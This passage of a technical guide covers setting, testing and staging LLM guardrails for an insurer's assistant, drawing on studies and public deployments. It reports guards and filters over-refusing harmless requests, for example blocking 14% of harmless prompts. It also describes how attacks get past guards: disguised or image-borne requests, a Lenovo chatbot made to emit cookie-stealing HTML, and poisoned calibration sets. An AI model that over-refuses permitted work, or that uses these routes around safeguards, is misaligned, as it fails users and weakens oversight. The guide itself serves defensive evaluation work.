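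Accurate guards aren't necessarily well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers it tested but finds their confidence less reliable. Some guards produce hardly any usable scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly zero or one, which left no room to adjust the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

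### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose wrongly blocking a customer costs the insurer £10 in staff time and goodwill, and a missed attack costs £200 on average. For a message with probability p of being an attack, passing it costs p × £200 on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × £10. Blocking is cheaper when p exceeds

false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost) = 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

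*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives this formula for security alerts and applies it to calibrated probabilities. The usual threshold of 50% would be right only if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

The insurer can also ask a member of staff to check a message. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) uses the same three actions (pass, escalate or block) for documents that an application retrieves. If a review costs £2 and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than passing the message when p × £200 exceeds £2 (p above 0.01), and cheaper than blocking it when (1 − p) × £10 exceeds £2 (p below 0.8).

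| Probability of an attack | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Pass |
| 1–80% | Send to staff |
| Above 80% | Block |

While Whitfield waits for the review, the assistant can answer general questions with its tools switched off. If more messages fall in the middle band than staff can read, a review actually costs more than £2 and the band should be narrower.

The costs also depend on what the assistant is about to do. If a missed attack could cost £5,000, staff review is worth its cost whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.04%. That threshold is lower than the overall attack rate of 0.1%, so the insurer might as well have staff approve every payment of that size.

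If the scores aren't calibrated, the insurer can compare thresholds by their measured errors. Hu uses the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For 100,000 requests, with one attack in 1,000 and £10 per false alarm, two settings of the same rail might compare like this:

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Total cost if a miss costs £200 | Total cost if a miss costs £2,000 |
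|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 1% | £10,990 | £19,990 |
| High threshold | 80% | 0.1% | £4,999 | £40,999 |
| No rail | 0% | 0% | £20,000 | £200,000 |

The low threshold is better only if a miss costs more than about £600. The insurer may not know exactly how much a miss costs, but it can probably tell whether the amount is above £600.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two common rules for setting a threshold that ignore how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The Youden index picks the threshold with the highest sum of recall and the share of harmless text passed. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, this amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The other rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful example in the test set, but a single example with an unusually low score can make the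 rail flag a large share of harmless traffic.

### Testing on the insurer's own traffic

The insurer can measure its rails as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real messages, including ones that the rails passed.
2. Have two people label each message separately, without seeing the rail's verdict, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
3. Add harmless messages that resemble attacks, and known attacks, as two separate sets.
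4. Keep some of each set hidden from whoever adjusts the rails.
5. Report the results for each set, language and group of users, with confidence intervals.

A purely random sample contains few attacks, so it makes sense to label more of the high-scoring messages. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that this remains valid, even with badly calibrated scores, if the team samples at random within each score band and weights the results by the size of the band. An audit of 100,000 messages might find:

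| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,094 | 300 | 26 | 95 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 800 | 1 | 5 |
| Everything else | 94,906 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 95%, but the last row makes it very uncertain. When a random sample of n messages contains no attacks, the true rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or 285 more attacks, so recall could be as low as 25%. A traffic sample therefore measures false alarms well but recall poorly, so the insurer also needs a set of known attacks.

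Labelling mistakes matter more when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses an LLM to label a daily sample. Pinterest accepts an LLM labeller only after comparing it with the majority vote of three people.

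Simple agreement between two people can hide such mistakes. Suppose each marks ten of 1,000 messages as attacks, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of the messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.49, the insurer should clarify its policy before attributing any errors to the rail.

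Harmless messages that resemble attacks should come from real people where possible. Whitfield might write "ignore my last message, I gave you the wrong policy number", which looks like an attempt to override the assistant's instructions. XSTest contains similar harmless prompts that use alarming words. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless text about security from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set blocked about a third of this text. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts.

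Extra training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the team's own curated test prompts, but most false alarms on the public text remained. A team that uses one LLM to write both its training examples and its test cases could easily miss this difference. Because the test prompts were chosen to be difficult, the insurer should report such results separately from its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

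Averages can hide a rail's poor performance for one group. If 95% of customers write in English and have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% write in Polish and have a rate of 6%, the overall rate is under 0.8%. In Hu's benchmark, two of the LLMs flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Hu's benchmark and *PIDS-Bench* are both in English, so the insurer can't use either to measure how a detector handles messages in Polish.

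Estimates from small groups also have wide confidence intervals. If a rail catches 190 of 200 attacks, the 95% interval for its recall is 91% to 97%. If it catches 19 of 20 attacks in Polish, the interval is 76% to 99%. These intervals assume independent examples, and twenty rewordings of one attack are closer to a single example. Confirming a very low false-positive rate also requires a large sample. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the insurer needs to test about 6,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm.

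### Why public benchmark scores transfer poorly

Benchmarks often combine attacks from some datasets with harmless text from others, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

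Fomin measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. With the usual random split into training and test data, the AUC for one Llama model was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, it fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8.0–16.5 points, and standard methods for making classifiers generalise didn't close the gap. The vendor's classifier wasn't trained on the insurer's traffic either, so the lower figure is the better guide.

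A filter with a good AUC can still make bad decisions, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym studied filters that look for planted false documents. In one test, they changed a superficial feature of the planted documents, and their own filter's miss rate at its existing threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%, although its AUC was still 0.953. A new threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, so much of the failure came from the threshold.

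Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations, 12 of which gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. A buyer should ask the vendor for that rate, and for results on data from a source the vendor didn't train on.

### Refusals by the guard and by the model

When a guarded assistant refuses 90% of attacks in a test, some of those refusals come from the model's own safety training. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately. The guard replaces a blocked answer with a fixed message, so an exact text search finds every block. An LLM then identifies refusals among the remaining answers. Both steps work on saved results, so the test doesn't need to be repeated.

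For the same text-only guard, the split depended on what the guard was given to read:

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks per 100 attacks | Model's refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

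The last row can happen only in a test, because a guard in a live system never receives the undisguised version. Benchmark files often store both versions side by side, so a test can easily give the guard the undisguised one. The insurer should send its test attacks through the finished application, so that each rail receives what it would receive from a customer.

The case in the first row could happen to the insurer, whose customers upload photographs and scanned invoices. In another test with harmful requests in images, one system refused all 100 requests, and its guard, which could read images, blocked 99 of them. Another system refused 91 of 100, but its guard read only text and blocked none. An insurer with the second system would lose nearly all its protection against such requests if it switched to a model that refused less.

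The guard's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the same requests without it. To measure the harm prevented, the team ran the attacks with and without the guard. In one case the guard blocked 28 of 100 attacks, but harmful answers fell only from 57 to 48. The insurer should run the same comparison on harmless messages, because on one family of models, the set-up with the fewest successful attacks refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

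### When nobody may read the traffic

Some contracts forbid staff to read customers' messages, which rules out labelling them. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft paper by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), describes a second model that receives the message and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. It learns from public labelled data, so nobody has to read the live messages. The team tested it on 13 datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of training.

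The three guards were right on 58–69% of the test items. Given instructions and ten examples, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a guard's verdict was right 79–84% of the time, in its best set-up for each guard. This is less surprising given that a guard has only two verdicts. Deciding that one is wrong means choosing the other, so the method is in effect a second, more capable guard.

A correctness model is useful for choosing which verdicts to trust. Accepting every verdict meant an error rate of 33–44%, depending on the guard. Accepting only the 38–52% of verdicts that the model ranked highest cut the error rate to 15%. The model's probabilities were off by at least 20 points on average, so the insurer can't add them up to estimate its rails' overall accuracy.

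A model still reads the messages, and the insurer needs permission for that too. The team also tried replacing each message with a numerical representation with added noise, meant to protect the message's content. At an error rate of 10%, that version could accept fewer than 2% of two guards' verdicts and 14% of the third's.

### Silent runs, review samples and appeals

A new rail should first run silently on live traffic, only flagging what it would block. If the insurer gets 10,000 messages a day, a rail with a false-positive rate of 0.05% will raise about 70 false alarms in two weeks, which is enough for staff to look for patterns. A silent run can't show how attackers will adapt once the rail starts to block them.

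Pal and colleagues at Uber first test each new policy on clear-cut examples, attacks and real traffic. They exclude the examples that prompted a change from the test of that change, and keep all variants of one attack together in either the development or the test data. If the policy passes, they run it without enforcing it and compare its verdicts with those of the current policy. They then enforce the new policy for a limited share of traffic, and restore the old one if the new one does worse.

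The team doesn't treat disagreement between two policies as an error, or agreement as proof that they are right, because both can be wrong. A stronger LLM labels sampled messages without seeing the guard's verdict. People then check the cases where the label and the verdict differ, and a sample of those where they match. The insurer should also review some passed messages every week, because reviewing blocked messages can't reveal the ones the guard should have blocked but didn't.

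Customers can help find false alarms. When a rail blocks Whitfield, the message she sees should include a button to ask for a human check, and staff should be able to release her request without changing the rail for everybody. If the reviewer finds the rail was wrong, her request can go into the test set, with her permission or after masking.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of the false-positive rate, however. Many customers will leave or phone instead, and some attackers will appeal too. If few Polish customers appeal, it may be because the appeal button is in English. Pinterest found only a weak correlation between its measured rate of violations and confirmed reports from users.

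*The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of security detection rules. The same could happen to the insurer's rails if staff add an exception after every successful appeal. Before adding an exception, the insurer should rerun the known attacks and give the exception an owner and an expiry date.

### Thresholds after a model update

An update can make a threshold wrong even if the rail hasn't changed. This is a particular risk for activation probes, which read the main model's internal numbers. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless messages are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the insurer sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the rail now flags about 9% of harmless messages.

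Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes in 18 comparisons between older and newer versions of open models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-trained version, and in two of the nine in the second group, which mostly compared successive instruction-trained models. In another comparison, the probe became too lenient and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

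The insurer can fix this by keeping a set of harmless messages, scoring them with the updated model and resetting the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. This method brought the average false-positive rate to within 4% of its target and needed no new labels. The stored messages need protection, though, because when the team replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

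Testing with harmless messages also can't reveal a loss of recall. In a test where an attacker controlled the update, detection of one type of harm fell without triggering either of the team's automatic checks. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, 47–99 per type, revealed the drop. The insurer should rerun both its harmless messages and its known attacks after every change to the main model, the guard model or the guard's instructions.

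Attacks change as well. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor had to update its guardrail for 15 new kinds of threat between April and June 2026. An automated process handled 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and human specialists took over.

### Logs without personal data

Most of this monitoring doesn't require the text of the messages. For each check, the insurer can record a random request number, the time, the language, the rail and its version, the score, the threshold, the action and the delay. These records are enough to plot block rates and notice a sudden change after an update. Pal and colleagues also keep raw prompts and responses out of routine metrics. For debugging, they retain only a sample of the text, minimise or redact it, limit access to it and set a date for deleting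 it.

Some fields can still identify a customer. A log that records the words a rail matched may contain the card number that the rail was meant to hide. Replacing Whitfield's policy number with an ordinary hash, a code calculated from the number, gives little protection because the number has only six digits. Anyone who knows the format can calculate all one million codes and look for hers. The insurer should use the random request number instead and keep the link to her account in a separate system, with its own access rules and deletion date.

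## Building the rails in from the start or adding them later

No team can build all these rails before its first test, so the insurer must choose which to build first. Some engineers want safety checks designed in from the start, while others advise waiting until real use shows what goes wrong. They disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly thinking of different parts of the system.

### The case for starting early

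OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) advises companies to make governance part of their core infrastructure "from day one". It recommends that teams write their policies as code, version them and ship them with every application. *Guardrails and safety*, a lesson on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, also argues that teams can't add safety at the end, because it affects every layer of an agent's design.

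Personal data is the best practical reason to build the rails in from the start. Suppose the insurer runs a 12-week pilot with 2,000 conversations a week and stores every message as the customer typed it. By the end, it has 24,000 unmasked conversations in its chat database and logs, and parts of them in a search index and in the spreadsheets that staff used for labelling. Masking added then protects only later conversations. Staff still have to find and clean the old copies and rebuild the index, and they may miss spreadsheets that were emailed to colleagues.

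Interfaces also take a lot of work to change. The UK's Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance and shows an answer only after checking all of it. The team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an average wait of 10.7 seconds and higher satisfaction when the team simulated faster answers. Streaming also tested well, but before adding it the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails, which it expects to be "a substantial bit of work".

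Recorded early traffic is useful as test data. Over two pilots, people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,508 questions and made 508 attempts to jailbreak it, or about one for every 52 questions. An insurer that had guessed one attack in 1,000 messages would set its thresholds quite differently after seeing such a figure. The Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped all 508 attempts, but that count would exclude any attacks nobody noticed.

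### The case for waiting

Drawing on their experience teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, Husain and Shankar argue in *AI Evals* that an LLM can fail in endless ways and that nobody can anticipate which ones will matter. They therefore recommend that teams write automated checks only for errors they have already found, except for specific constraints known in advance, such as a ban on mentioning competitors.

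The advocates of waiting are writing about evaluators, which usually grade answers after the customer has received them. The argument for waiting is in one way stronger for rails, because a bad rail turns away a customer, while a bad evaluator misleads the team. But they don't advise waiting in every case. A companion page, *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, recommends rails for clear-cut, serious failures such as leaked personal data and malformed JSON.

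Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes failures that a team might not have predicted. The team turned recurring problems from an evaluation, including unsafe referrals and stereotyped assumptions, into written policies in English and Farsi. Guards with access only to the text then often approved answers they couldn't verify, such as a referral to an organisation that might not exist, so adding such a rail can give a team confidence without improving safety.

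A rail can also hide a fault in the application. Suppose the insurer's prompt contains last year's excess (the amount a customer pays towards a claim), and an output rail replaces every wrong figure with the policy clause. Customers see the right amount, so nobody corrects the prompt, and the error reappears when the rail times out. Husain and Shankar advise teams to fix the prompt first and build expensive evaluators only for failures that persist.

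Models and tools change quickly too. In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part III)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) recommended "strategic procrastination" over building custom tools to validate structured output, because model providers would have to solve that problem for all their customers. They were largely right about formats, since the large providers' structured-output modes now follow a schema almost every time. But they also listed guardrails among the parts of a product with lasting value and called models the least durable part. *What We’ve Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs*, which covers the same project, mentions that Voiceflow saw a 10% drop on an intent classification task after switching versions of an OpenAI model.

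Early code may not last either. The first GOV.UK Chat prototype dates from July 2023. Eight months later, its developers decided to port everything to a single new application, and they accepted in *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) that this meant "going backwards in progress before going forward". They would have had to port any rail in the prototype too.

Finally, every rail needs upkeep. Husain and Shankar say an LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. A team with five judges would need more than 500 labelled examples, perhaps before it knew whether customers wanted the assistant.

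### A missing check and two overcautious filters

*The Complete Guide to Building AI Guardrails* (Bronsdon, 2025) describes a flaw that security researchers exposed in Lenovo's customer support chatbot. A single 400-character message could make the chatbot produce harmful HTML, which an attacker could use to steal session cookies, the data that keeps people logged in. The stolen cookies could have given the attacker access to Lenovo's support systems.

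Bronsdon attributes the flaw in Lenovo's chatbot to missing input and output checks. His employer, Galileo, sells guardrails, but he has a good case here. Encoding special characters before display stops a browser from running the model's text as code, however the attacker words the request. Lenovo could have added this encoding before anyone used the chatbot, because it doesn't depend on predicting what users will type.

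Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* cites a comparison by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which one major platform's input guardrails blocked 14% of harmless prompts. Most of the blocked prompts were requests to review code. A software company that switched on this filter by default would damage the feature its developers use most.

Until Anthropic retrained its first biology filter for Claude Fable 5, almost everyone who asked an ordinary biology question got a less capable assistant. The risk in biology is serious enough that launching with a cautious filter may still have been right, but an insurer has no similar reason to divert every question about fire.

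### How much anyone has measured

Most of this advice rests on experience. OpenAI says automated governance gets pilots into production in weeks instead of quarters, but gives no figures. Husain and Shankar call their own answers "sharp opinions", and their estimate that evaluation and error analysis take 60–80% of development time comes from projects they worked on. The Government Digital Service has evidence from thousands of users and several versions of its product, but its published accounts don't compare adding guardrails early with adding them late. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) recommends defining success criteria before making changes, which is closer to the evaluation-first approach that Husain and Shankar generally advise against. Both teams recommend reading the outputs closely.

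The value of revising a rail is better documented. Pal and colleagues at Uber tested successive versions of a guard's written policy on the same 2,000 messages.

| Policy | Missed, out of 996 that it should block | Wrongly blocked, out of 1,004 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 249 | 37 |
| With a list of permitted requests | 99 | 37 |
| After refining that list | 47 | 36 |

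These results give some support to both sides. The first rough policy was already useful, catching 75% of what it should have. Revision removed 81% of the misses without blocking more harmless messages, which suggests that a team shouldn't spend long perfecting its first version. The figures can't show what Uber would have gained or lost by introducing the guard earlier or later.

### Sorting the parts by the cost of adding them later

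OpenAI's guide to building agents takes a middle course. OpenAI advises developers to start with data privacy and content safety, cover the risks they have already identified, and add rails as real failures appear. The insurer can make this more precise by comparing the cost of building a part now with the expected cost of waiting. Building now is cheaper when

c + u × m < p × r

Here c is the cost of building the part now, u is its monthly upkeep, and m is the number of months before the team would otherwise add it. The chance that the team will need the part is p, and r is the cost of adding it later, including any clean-up and harm in the meantime. With invented costs in working days and a wait of six months, two parts might compare like this:

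| Part | Build now | Upkeep for six months | Chance of needing it | Add later | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking before storage | 5 | 3 | 95% | 30 | 28.5 |
| Custom toxicity classifier | 10 | 12 | 60% | 11 | 6.6 |

Masking takes 8 days of work now, against an expected 28.5 later. The classifier takes 22 days now, against an expected 6.6 later. The classifier may matter just as much to customers, but adding it later takes hardly more work than building it now. The comparison changes when the assistant opens to the public, because r then includes the harm an abusive reply could do. If that harm were equivalent to another 40 days of work, the expected total for waiting would rise to 30.6 days, and the insurer should have the classifier ready.

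The other parts sort in much the same way:

| Part | When to build it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the code where rails can run | Prototype | Adding them later means changing every program that calls the model |
| Masking before logs and indexes | Before the first real message | Nobody can reliably recall every copy |
| Schemas and rules for tool calls | With each tool | Other programs will come to depend on free text |
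| A log of each rail's decisions | Prototype | Nobody can reconstruct past decisions without one |
| The source of every indexed passage | With the index | Staff need it to delete a document's passages |
| Off-the-shelf guard models | Internal pilot | They are easy to replace |
| Thresholds | After labelling some traffic | An early guess will probably be wrong |
| Custom classifiers and probes | After a failure persists | Later training data will be better |

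The places where rails run can be almost empty at first. The insurer needs one function that the application calls at every point on the request path:

```
check(position, text, context)
    -> action, new_text, score, rule_version
```

In the prototype, most calls can return "pass". The context should include the logged-in customer, the source of the text and the previous turns, even if the first rails ignore them. If the function accepts only text, a rail added later can't check whether an address belongs to Whitfield or to her neighbour, and the team will have to change every call to fix that. The function should also accept an answer in pieces, so the insurer can introduce streaming without redesigning it.

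GOV.UK Chat followed a similar pattern. *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the developers added a check on answers after attack tests exposed problems they didn't think prompts could solve. They considered a separate LLM call for each rule and a fine-tuned model, but chose a single GPT-4o call to meet the pilot date. They accepted that it would miss some bad answers in a closed pilot and planned to assess its false positives in use.

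GOV.UK Chat has since moved to Anthropic's models. But according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, an LLM still checks each answer at the same point, and the rules are in a configuration file. A team can rewrite such rules or replace the model that applies them without rebuilding the rest of the application.

### What the GDPR requires from the outset

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, requires a controller to take appropriate measures both when it decides how to process personal data and during the processing. A pilot that uses real customers' messages already processes personal data, so the insurer can't leave data protection until the public launch. The UK GDPR contains the same basic duty.

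Article 25 requires measures that put data-protection principles into effect. Its example of a measure is pseudonymisation, and its example of a principle is data minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose needs. It doesn't require any particular detector. The controller has to weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people. A simple masking rail may therefore be enough for a small test with invented claims but not for a service that handles thousands of medical details.

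The "by default" part covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the service works, shows how one team dealt with each of these.

| What the default covers | GOV.UK Chat | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Rejects questions with a phone number, email address or card number before storing them | Mask these values, since a claim may need them |
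| Extent of processing | Doesn't train models on the questions | Use pilot messages only to run and test the assistant |
| Storage period | Keeps questions and answers for 12 months | Delete raw text sooner and keep the decision log |
| Access | Limits access to team members with permission | Give claims staff only the cases they handle |

GOV.UK Chat's pattern check can't find names, so a question containing "dana whitfield" would pass it and be stored. The service also removes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data before it builds its index. That filter also excludes other unsuitable material, and it reduces more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. Removing a document before indexing is much easier than finding all its passages in the index afterwards.

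Article 35 also requires an assessment of the impact on people before any processing likely to put their rights at high risk. An assistant that handles claims with health details may well need one. The Government Digital Service completed its assessment and a security check in September 2025, and published the record that October. The insurer should start its own while it can still change the design.

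Buying a product doesn't transfer these duties, because Article 25 binds the controller, which is the insurer. OpenAI described Privacy Filter in its announcement as one component of a privacy-by-design system and warned that it isn't a compliance certification. A breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports that the heads of four UK regulators, including those for data protection and financial services, wrote to ministers on 16 November 2026. They similarly said existing law already applies to personal AI agents and that firms must meet their obligations before launching one.

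None of this requires the insurer to add a toxicity classifier on the first day. A hastily built filter can even make compliance harder if it logs every flagged message, because that log is another store of personal data.

### A plan for three stages

The insurer can open the assistant to more people in stages and add rails as the possible harm grows.

| Stage | Users and data | What to add |
|---|---|---|
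| Prototype | Developers with invented claims | The check function, masking, tool schemas, business rules, safe display and the decision log |
| Internal pilot | Staff from several departments | Access checks on documents, a written policy, and guard models that only flag |
| Public launch | A limited number of customers | Blocking, fallback messages, appeals and staff approval of payments |

To test the prototype, developers should send 50 invented names, phone numbers and policy numbers through every feature, including the ones that fail. They should then search the logs, error reports, index and backups for the original values. If they find any in a place that should hold only masked text, the assistant isn't ready for real data. They should also request incorrect refunds and confirm that the payment code rejects every one.

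The pilot needs testers who didn't build the assistant. Njoku (2026), in *How to Build Production-Grade AI Guardrails for Enterprise Applications*, describes building an internal assistant in less than two weeks and getting excellent feedback from fellow engineers. Problems appeared in the first week after colleagues from other departments joined the test. Njoku concluded that a carefully written prompt isn't enough to protect data.

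Attack testing belongs in this stage too. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team found jailbreaks during internal testing and strengthened its guardrails before the public pilot. The team still warned users that further jailbreaks were possible.

Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 varied conversations and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. The insurer could require 100 random conversations in a row without a new kind of failure. That would probably reveal any failure that affects more than 3% of conversations, but not a rare, expensive one, so the insurer should also rerun its known attacks. It could allow at most eight wrongful blocks in 3,000 harmless messages, which would give reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. The rails should meet that limit while they only flag messages, before they start blocking them.

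The public launch should start small. According to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*, GOV.UK Chat went from a few internal users to about 1,000 people in central government. A later web pilot had 10,136 users. For the app, the team capped the trial at 2,000 users and four weeks, and gave 641 people access before deciding to open the service to everyone with the app. A fixed end date helps because the insurer then has to decide to continue and can't let a flawed test run on.

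During the first month, staff should approve every payment. OpenAI recommends human oversight of risky actions until a team has reason to trust its agent. The insurer could admit more customers after a month with no confirmed data leak and no wrong payment request that passed every check and reached staff, if reviewers are also answering appeals within a day. After a serious failure, the assistant should return to the previous stage until the team has fixed the cause and added the case to its tests.

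The insurer should also decide when to remove a rail. If a rail has gone six months without catching anything the others would have missed, the team can set it back to flagging for a few weeks. The team can then delete it if its alarms still add nothing, unless it guards against something rare and very costly, such as a payment to a stranger.
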